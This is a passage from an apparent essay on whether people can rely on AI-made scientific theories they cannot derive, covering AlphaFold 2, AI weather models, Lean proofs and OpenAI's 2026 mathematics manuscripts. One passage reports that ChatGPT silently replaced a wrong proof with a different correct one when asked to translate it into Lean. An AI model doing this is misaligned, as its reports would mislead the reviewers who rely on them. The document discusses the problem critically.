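Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, concludes that AI does not deepen opacity. Even manufacturers only partly know how their measuring instruments work, and physicists constantly re-evaluate the resulting uncertainties. He does find it new that people may not know what a network has learned from its data. If he is right, the level of opacity cannot distinguish machine-only theories from the lattice calculation of the proton's mass. The difference is that people chose the lattice calculation's assumptions and can state them.

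In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti argues that Humphreys was too pessimistic in thinking that machine learning pushes people out of the centre of science. Ratti says that scientists control a method to the extent that it responds to the standards of their field (tracking) and that someone can use those standards to explain how it reached its result (tracing).

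Ratti thinks opacity matters for some goals and not for others. In cancer research, a biologist cannot turn a large network into an account of which molecules act on which, so the network fails as an explanation. But opacity does little harm to a biologist who wants to sort tumours into types, because they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. He also points out that people make most of the decisions around a network. They pose the problem, choose the data and decide what counts as success, for example whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

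The point about goals is persuasive, and it amounts to saying that people can check a classifier they cannot run. The point about human decisions supports the argument less. Deciding that missed tumours are worse than false alarms gives people a say in what the network is for, but it doesn't help them find out why it missed a particular tumour. Ratti also cautions that because networks are good at prediction and poor at explanation, using them pushes biologists towards prediction, so the tool partly shapes the standards by which they judge it.

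### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape often determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It uses the aligned sequences to find positions that tend to change together. If a mutation at position 20 often comes with one at position 85, the two may touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one has to fit a change in the other.
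3. A part of the network called the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. A protein with 300 amino acids has 90,000 such pairs.
4. Another part turns the table into positions for the atoms, and the program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
5. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

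People understood the idea in step 2 long before AlphaFold. The rules for steps 3 and 4 came from training on about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, and nobody wrote them.

The decisive test was CASP14 in 2020, a contest to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Each prediction's score was the average of the percentages of amino acids that lay within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

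People cannot run AlphaFold 2, but they can check its predictions one protein at a time. Boge puts the number of structures known from experiment at about 300,000 and the number of AI predictions at over 200 million, so most of the predictions have not been checked. Biologists also decide where to use AlphaFold 2. *Quo Vadis?* gives the example of Pfs48/45, a protein the malaria parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito. The leading experimental methods had failed to give its structure, and in 2022 researchers obtained it by combining experiments with an AlphaFold 2 prediction. How far biologists should trust such predictions is in dispute.

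AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins but is not a theory of how they fold. Kaiser and colleagues cite the biochemist Alan Fersht's remark that working out a protein's folding pathway is a different sort of challenge from predicting its final structure.

### AI weather models

GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, describes the air at about a million points around the globe with 227 numbers each, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, and produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, which take less than a minute in total. It learned from 39 years of past weather. In 2023 its developers compared it with the best physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 1,380 combinations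 of quantity, height and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of them.

National and international forecasters now use such models every day. ECMWF put its own AI model into operation in February 2025 alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts at once to show the range of likely outcomes. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with models built on GraphCast. The main one used 0.3 percent of the computing power of the physics-based forecast and predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately at longer range, but their intensity less accurately.

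Nobody could run AI weather models by hand, but checking them is easy because people can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. People also still have a theory of the weather that they wrote themselves, and the AI models depend on it. Physics-based programs helped produce the record of past weather that the networks trained on, and they still prepare the starting values for most forecasts.

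Applying the models is harder, because forecasters most need to know whether to trust them for a storm unlike any on record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from the training data of an AI weather model, then tested it on category 5 storms. The model failed to forecast them and underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans. A physics-based model can also fail on an extreme storm, but its equations do not depend on whether a similar storm has happened before.

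### The network that learned orbits

The network trained on simulated orbits predicted positions well but gave nonsensical forces. It is a useful test because people already know the right theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) generated 10 million sequences, each giving the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match to the data.

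To test its force predictions, they trained it further on the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, then did the same with 10,000 simulated solar systems. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the numbers, to look for the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. According to one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*)), where *m* is one of the two masses, so distance makes no difference. Anyone with a calculator can use this formula, but it isn't a law of nature. A comparison model that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law for every sample, so the task was possible.

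Vafa and colleagues also gave the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the network could not have learned the mass from the positions. The planets in these simulations do not pull on one another, so a planet's mass has no effect on its path. Given the two forces, the network only had to account for distance. A separate network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

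Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. The network seems to have kept little beyond what it needed to predict moves. The researchers also found that networks whose behaviour reflected the true board more closely did better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. This suggests that a network can be excellent at one task but unreliable when applied to a related one.

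The method can compare a network only with a theory that someone proposes. It showed that the orbit network was not using Newton's law, but not what the network was using instead. The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the observation that the reason for the failure is still unclear.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Can people run it? | Can people check it? | Can people apply it? |
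|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger's equation for hydrogen | Yes | Yes, with a spectroscope | Yes |
| Proton's mass on a lattice | Only simplified cases | Yes, by measuring protons | Yes, since they know its assumptions |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Yes, one protein at a time | Mostly, with help from its test record |
| AI weather models | No | Yes, every day | Mostly, but less so for unprecedented storms |
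| Network trained on orbits | No | Yes, against Newton's law | For positions, but not for forces |
| Network that sorts collisions | The sums, but without a derivation | Through simulated collisions | Only as far as the simulation is reliable |
| Theory with ungraspable concepts (hypothetical) | No | Only if its predictions come in familiar terms | No |

None of the existing systems is a machine-only theory in the full sense, because people can check all of them at least to some extent. This is partly because people chose the questions, such as where the atoms are or how warm it will be on Thursday, and already had ways to find the answers.

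As of June 2026, no AI system had produced a new theoretical framework, meaning a new set of concepts, such as space-time in general relativity, with rules that connect them. That is the date of the latest sources in *Quo Vadis?*, which found no AI discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in the history of science. AI systems have written proofs of open problems in mathematics, and in 2026 the language model GPT-5.2 Pro helped physicists simplify formulas for the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, and identify a general pattern behind them. That work was an advance within a framework that people had built in the 1970s, and researchers could verify it. Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote that they saw no mechanism by which machines could bring about a scientific revolution. In June 2024 Kaiser and colleagues proposed conditions that such a mechanism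 would have to meet, but they called meeting them a moonshot.

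## Can people rely on results they can check but not derive?

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, which Marin Mersenne had listed as a prime number in 1644, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result in about a quarter of an hour without knowing how Cole found it.

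Cole's factors suggest a reply to the objection from hand computation. People may still be able to check a theory they can no longer run, and perhaps that is enough. Hand computation mattered most because it helped people find out whether predictions were correct and why some of them failed. An advocate of machine-made theories can argue that checking the result does the first at least as well. Deriving a result by hand did not guarantee that it was correct either, since Feynman and Schwinger both derived the same wrong number.

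The reply is at its best in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a widely used proof checker. Checking a theorem with it takes three steps.

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. Every term in it has an exact definition, which rests on other definitions and finally on a few basic rules and axioms.
2. Someone writes a proof in the same language. This can be a person or an AI system, and the proof can be as long and ugly as they like.
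3. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

Lean's kernel is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can read it, and programmers have written independent versions that recheck the same proofs. Nobody has to trust whatever wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects bad ones. When a proof fails, Lean also points to a step that failed, roughly as French did for Feynman.

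Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, an old and very hard problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mistake in the definition of "prime" included every odd number, the conjecture would be trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two. Lean's standard definitions can also surprise people. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and "a − b + b = a" is false when a is 2 and b is 3.

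People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and check that nobody has added an extra axiom or left a gap in the proof. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

### Four colours

Mathematicians argued about machine-checked results long before AI systems produced any. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough for any flat map, even if countries sharing a border must have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error in it.

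Kempe's strategy remained useful despite his mistake. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider the smallest of them. Like any map, it must contain a country with at most five neighbours. If a country has only three, shrinking it away leaves a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. When the country is put back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Ruling out four neighbours takes a little more work, and Kempe's error was in the case of five.

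In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced that case with a long list of arrangements of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest bad map would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in that map. The first version of the list had nearly 2,000 arrangements, and checking them took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, a calculation too long for any person to go through in full.

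The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and grasp the whole. Nobody could survey this one, so he argued that either the theorem still had no proof or mathematicians had begun to count something like an experiment as a proof. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who earns great respect with ordinary proofs and later replaces his arguments with "Simon says". His colleagues go on accepting his theorems. Tymoczko thought that accepting a theorem because a computer had checked it took much the same form. Simon's colleagues reason as in the overlap argument, trusting him where they can't follow him because he was right where they could.

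Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997, with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof checker Coq (now called Rocq). He formalized both the handwritten argument and the computer's part, and proved that the case-checking program was correct.

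After Gonthier's proof, people had to trust only a general checker that many had used for other things, and a statement about maps that they could read for themselves, instead of special-purpose programs and hundreds of pages of hand-checked cases. That settles the theorem's truth about as firmly as anybody could ask. The proof is still not surveyable, meaning that people can't grasp it as Tymoczko demanded, although they did grasp the plan. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding the plan is partly why mathematicians came to accept the Appel–Haken proof, and warn that an AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

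### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI tested this possibility on a large scale in August 2026, when it published ten results from an AI model. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model also formalized each result in Lean. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, a problem that proof checkers don't check for.

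In September OpenAI announced a proof that some smooth flows break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean version in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. To show how this can happen, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).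 Lean accepted this proof, but that was no evidence for the original argument.

In the Navier–Stokes case, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on), while the closest Lean versions require five. Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude only that the written proof needs the same review as any other. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

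Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no translator could be perfect. Their result covers all possible texts, so it is little guide to how often translators go wrong on ordinary ones. A mismatch between a paper's proof and its formal translation hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who spends months on the paper to learn the method.

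On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, chosen from about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. About 156 of the results (42 percent) came with complete Lean proofs, and more than 200 did not. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will release more formalizations as it obtains them.

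OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned in its notes to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A company representative said about 50 percent were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

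Two of the results show how much difference formalization makes. One is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The model's 199-page paper claims to prove that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. The result has a Lean proof, which someone outside the company has rerun. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. The other result is that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mathematician who wants to rely on it has three papers to check. Nobody had confirmed those two results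 when Leech and his colleagues wrote on 10 October.

Leech and colleagues noted that, even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is manageable for nine lines about the zeta function, but it takes more work when someone must first build the problem's definitions in Lean.

Cole's situation is reversed for the unformalized papers, which take less time to produce than to check. OpenAI estimates that the average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts usually need months or years to accept a major result, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper, about a favourite problem of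 his, so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have binned it. Others disagreed about the quality, and Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better.

In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that includes quantum chromodynamics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct, so others cannot check it yet. Physicists had been calculating the proton's mass from quantum chromodynamics for years without such a proof.

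### Trusting a method for its record

A proof checker's kernel cannot check predictions about the world. People can only compare some of those predictions with what happens and decide how far to trust the rest. In 2018 Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, an account of when such trust is reasonable. It adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the result of a simulation they cannot follow, provided the simulation is reliable, and they name four kinds of evidence for its reliability.

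- *Verification and validation.* Developers test whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its output agrees with measurements.
- *Robustness.* Researchers change the model or its assumptions and see whether the result holds up.
- *Track record.* They look at where the method and its parts have succeeded and failed before.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge whether the model suits the question and whether its answers make sense.

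AI weather models do well by these standards because forecasters test them daily and can spot a storm that looks wrong. A theory only machines can use would do worse. Its users could check one AI system against another, but systems trained on the same data may share faults. If no one understood its concepts, there would also be no experts to consult.

The hardest question for reliabilism is what a method is reliable at. Suppose a method has been right in 1,000 tests out of 1,000. If it failed 0.3 percent of the time, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing this, so its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. In general, *n* successes without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 3/*n*. But this estimate applies to the next case only if that case is of the same kind as the earlier ones. People could not have learned from the record of the weather model trained without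 strong hurricanes that category 5 storms were a different kind of case.

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, accepts that physicists have long used simulations whose steps nobody could survey. But he thinks the answers are fragile, that somebody very skilled has to check them, and that checking will take more work as AI systems solve the easier problems. Machines built to do the checking would be opaque too, and would need checking themselves. Lean avoids this last problem because people can read its kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, but no such program is available outside mathematics.

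### Medicines nobody could explain

Medicine may be a better precedent for this kind of trust than physics. On 16 October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave a patient ether for surgery on his neck. Within months surgeons in Europe were using it too, though nobody knew how it worked. Researchers now trace much of the effect of general anaesthetics to particular proteins in nerve cells, but the account is still incomplete.

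Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. In a trial published in 1970, Danish researchers took 84 patients who had been doing well on lithium, kept 45 on it and switched 39 to dummy pills. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking what. Over five months, 21 of the 39 relapsed and none of the 45 did. If lithium did nothing, the chance that all 21 relapses would fall in the dummy-pill group would be about two in a billion.

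Doctors who used ether or lithium without a theory for calculating the drugs' effects were in much the same position as people who use a machine's predictions. Yet hardly anybody thinks they were wrong to use these drugs. This counts against the relevance premise if the premise means that nobody may rely on something without being able to derive what it does, because trials can justify relying on it instead.

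A trial's findings are fairly narrow, though. The Danish trial showed that patients like the 84 it studied, at the doses they took and over those five months, relapsed less often on lithium. It did not show why, whether the benefit would last twenty years, or how very different patients would respond. Doctors had to learn such things from further trials and experience, including that the dangerous level of lithium in the blood is not far above the useful level, so patients have regular blood tests.

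Doctors who used chloroform knew that it usually worked and sometimes killed, but without an explanation for the deaths they didn't know what to watch for. They began using it in 1847, and early in 1848 a fifteen-year-old English girl, Hannah Greener, died within minutes of inhaling it for an operation on her toenail. Such deaths were rare, perhaps one in several thousand patients, and for decades doctors disagreed about whether chloroform stopped the breathing or the heart. Two commissions in Hyderabad, in 1888 and 1889, experimented on animals and concluded that breathing always stopped first, so a doctor could prevent deaths by watching the breathing. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed that even a light dose could throw a cat's heart into a fatal rhythm. The commissions had an explanation, but it was wrong, so people can also be misled by thinking they understand.

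Medicine is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Doctors can test each of the few claims made for a drug, but a theory makes predictions about endless cases, most of which nobody will test before relying on them. Lithium is also the same substance today as it was in 1949, while a company may replace its AI model every few months, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

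### Where testing runs out

By January 1986, the space shuttle programme had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. The coldest launch had been at about 12 degrees Celsius, and the forecast for *Challenger*'s next launch was close to freezing. Engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching. They had few measurements, but they knew that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints sprang back into shape more slowly when cold. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

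A record of 24 successes is weak evidence, since by the rule above it is compatible with a failure rate of about 12 percent. Even 24,000 warm launches would not have shown that it was safe to launch in the cold. The engineers had reason to treat cold weather as a different kind of case because they knew roughly how the seal worked. Someone relying only on the machine's record has to guess which differences matter. Deutsch's oracle would not have this problem, because by assumption it is never wrong.

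Tests can also miss harm that is rare or slow to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues reported a very rare vaginal cancer in eight young women. The mothers of seven of them had taken the drug. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 eventually got the cancer. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one case, researchers would have had to follow about 3,000 exposed daughters for some twenty years. A machine's forecast of the climate in 2100, or of whether a way of storing nuclear waste is safe, would be even harder to check in time.

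Whether people can rely on checked results also depends on who chooses the tests. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 useless compounds and counts as a success any result that luck would produce one time in twenty. About 50 will succeed, and people who see only those 50 may think the system is very good at finding drugs. AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14 did not have this problem, because the organizers chose the proteins.

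Proofs are safer from this sort of selection. If OpenAI's model failed on 3,600 problems, that does not weaken its Lean proofs for the others. But the failures matter for the proofs nobody has checked, because they show how often the model goes wrong. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, since nobody at OpenAI seems likely to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

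Heidari and Mohseni see the same danger in science generally, since an AI system can do both the research and the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its mistakes. A check has to be at least partly independent of the system it is checking. They think this independence requires humans who understand the work, until people have some other way to confirm that AI systems are reliable and pursue the right ends.

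The reply from checking is therefore strong when people choose the questions, soon find out the answers, and stay close to conditions they have tested. Weather forecasts for ordinary days meet all three requirements, so it would be unreasonable to reject one because nobody can derive it by hand. The reply is weaker when people want to use a theory in untested conditions, which is often why they want a theory. Einstein's formula let people work out for themselves where Newton's law stops being accurate enough, but people with a theory only machines can use would have to ask the machine and then decide whether to believe its answer. The reply doesn't apply when nobody can check the theory's predictions.

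### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose that science distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A *verified* finding is one that people have checked for correctness by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood* finding is a verified one that members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof may learn that a theorem is true without learning why. By this standard, OpenAI's formalized theorems are verified, but they are not understood until mathematicians can explain their key ideas and use the methods on new problems. The 200 or so results without Lean proofs are not verified unless someone has checked them in another way.

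They suggest four rules for results that are verified but not yet understood.

- *Labelling.* A paper with a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a result nobody understands should state that it does.
- *Building understanding.* Funders should pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions should give credit for it.
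- *Priority.* Researchers should start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people should value or pursue.

People may use a verified result before anyone can explain it, as they did with anaesthetics. The rules are meant to track how much a field relies on things that nobody in it can explain.

Heidari and Mohseni also allow researchers to skip the work of understanding and leave an investigation entirely to AI in emergencies where a faster answer would save many lives. They require that the stakes be exceptional, that the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, that researchers disclose what they have done, and that the results get priority for later explanation.

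The dependence rule would have been useful in October, when one sign error spoiled three manuscripts. But the labels could mislead, because "verified" can mean very different things. A Lean proof of the result about the zeta function covers every zero, whereas a drug trial covers only certain patients for a certain time. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish what replication and formal proof establish, but their labels don't record the difference. A label that also gave the conditions under which people had tested a result would have helped with *Challenger*, because nobody had launched below 12 degrees.

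A second difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether a result counts as understood. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is easier to police than how people use AI, since reviewers can ask authors to explain their result. That works for researchers who publish in journals and face questions at conferences. It works less well for a company that posts hundreds of manuscripts online, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that companies are not bound by a scientific community's norms in the same way. OpenAI has at least promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI, which roughly matches the third rule, though a workshop on a 199-page proof will take much longer than three hours.

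## Is relying on an AI system like relying on a human expert?

Most scientists already use results they could not derive. Few chemists who look up the energy of helium have worked through Hylleraas's calculation, and few physicists who quote the five-loop coefficient could reproduce it. So an advocate of machine-made theories can reply that only a minority could ever do these calculations by hand, that everyone else trusted them, and that a scientist who trusts an AI system is doing much the same.

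In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) explains why taking someone's word can be reasonable. He believes relativity is correct although he cannot follow the mathematics, and after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubts he ever could. He argues that his belief is rational because he has good reasons to believe that physicists have good reasons for it.

Reasons to trust a physicist are not evidence for relativity. When Hardwig learns that a physicist has evidence for relativity, the case for the theory gets no stronger. He has evidence only that she knows what she is talking about. He concludes that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence itself. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, but that only adds people to the chain.

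*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) explains why Hardwig thought large collaborations could not avoid this dependence. No one person could do an experiment that takes 300 years of work, and people who insisted on checking everything their colleagues did would have to do it all again. So nobody can vouch for the whole result. Either only the group knows it, or each member knows it but relies on trust in colleagues for much of the justification.

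When people rely on experts who rely on other experts, it sometimes turns out that nobody at the end of the chain has done the work. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that he and his colleagues had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof ran to thousands of pages in hundreds of papers, but Gorenstein had been misinformed about one case, which another mathematician had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. They could do this because the earlier work was on paper and they had the training to see what was missing. Nobody could do the same for a theory that only machines can use, where the chain would end with an AI system.

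### Someone to trust

Koskinen uses "trust" in a demanding sense that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. People who rely on a shelf are disappointed if it falls, but people who trust a colleague to report her measurements honestly are betrayed if she invents them. In this sense, people can trust only someone who can take responsibility for what they do. Many philosophers hold that science needs such trust, because collaborators often lack the expertise to check each other's work. Peer review, training and good records reduce this need but cannot remove it.

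On this view, scientists can reasonably use an instrument they do not understand as long as somebody does understand it and answers for it. Someone crossing a bridge, for example, trusts the engineers rather than the bridge. Koskinen argues that systems trained on data do not meet this condition, because they are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, even to their developers. Nobody fully understands how such a system works, so nobody can take full responsibility for it, including for choices with a moral side, such as which kind of error matters more. Ratti's tumour classifiers are a partial exception, since people do make that choice for them.

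One of Koskinen's examples is a sticker designed by Tom Brown and his colleagues, a small round patch of swirling colours that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Nobody is entirely sure why it works. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might well miss a subtler mistake.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why it is reasonable to depend on these systems, though she doesn't tell scientists to stop using them. She also agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when an AI system only suggests an idea and people then justify it by other means. This covers a lot of present practice, including the use of AI to find molecules that a laboratory then tests, but it would not cover a machine-only theory, because people could not test it for themselves.

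### Reliability instead of trust

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists who rely on an opaque system need it to be reliable but don't need anyone to understand it. His counterexample is AlphaFold 2, which he thinks biologists can depend on even though nobody understands everything it learned in training. In his view, what matters is whether trustworthy researchers have properly carried out tests that convincingly show the system is reliable for the purpose at hand.

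The requirement about the researchers makes trust necessary again. Biologists who cite AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14 trust the organizers to have kept the true structures secret and scored the predictions fairly, and the organizers can be held responsible if they didn't. So Ortmann and Koskinen both want accountable people involved. Koskinen requires those people to understand the system, while Ortmann requires only that they have tested it.

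With AlphaFold 2, Hardwig's chain still ends with people who have evidence, but their evidence is for a different claim. The organizers of CASP14 know that AlphaFold 2 was usually right about the proteins they tested, but they don't know the shape of a protein that no laboratory has examined. When Hylleraas gave a figure for the energy of helium, a sceptic could ask him for his reasons for that particular figure. A biologist who doubts one of AlphaFold 2's predicted structures can only ask the organizers how often its other predictions were right.

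Ortmann's account works well for AlphaFold 2 and most of the AI systems that scientists use today. It does not help with a theory that nobody can check, because no researcher, however trustworthy, could establish that the theory was reliable.

### What responsibility requires

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen asks too much of the people who take responsibility for an AI system. Taking responsibility for a system might mean understanding everything relevant about how it works, or it might mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Koskinen's argument depends on the first, stricter meaning, which Peters thinks nobody should accept.

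Peters gives two examples of people who are responsible for things they do not fully understand. Parents often have no idea why their three-year-old does what he does, yet the law commonly holds them liable for damage he causes. Researchers do not fully know how their own minds reach a conclusion, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not be responsible even for their own work, which is absurd. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let AI companies avoid blame too easily by saying that nobody understands their products.

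Peters is right about the companies, and his example of the parents shows that people can be responsible for things they do not understand. But people can take responsibility for something by accepting the blame or by answering questions about it. The parents can pay for a broken window without being able to explain it. Feynman did both. He apologized in print, and French could go through his working. If a prediction from a machine-only theory turned out wrong, the company behind it could apologize and pay compensation, but it could not show anyone the faulty step, as somebody always could with a theory people could compute by hand.

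The example of the opaque researcher has a different weakness. Koskinen points out that scientists accept a claim on the basis of a justification that others can examine, which need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. Nobody has to know how a physicist came to guess that ψ decays exponentially in hydrogen, because the steps after the guess show that it works. For the same reason, Koskinen is not persuaded by a comparison with memory, which people rely on without knowing how it works. Memory often fails, so historians do not accept a recollection as evidence without question.

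Peters answers that researchers often make up their reasons afterwards, and that programs can also produce after-the-fact explanations of a network's outputs. But others can check a derivation even if somebody thought of it afterwards. An explanation of a network is usually a rough account of which input features affected the output, and even an accurate account may give no reason to believe that output. If a program could supply an argument for a prediction that people could follow and test, Peters's comparison would hold, but people could then check that prediction without the machine.

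Peters also notes that much AI-based science does not need opaque systems. When the data come with naturally meaningful features, simple models that people can follow often do as well as deep networks. Simple models did worse in Schwartz's example of recognising top quarks, so they can replace deep networks only for some problems.

### Instrument or expert

Scientists sometimes treat a neural network as an instrument and sometimes as a colleague. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on a neural network, but argues that these grounds differ from their grounds for relying on instruments or experts.

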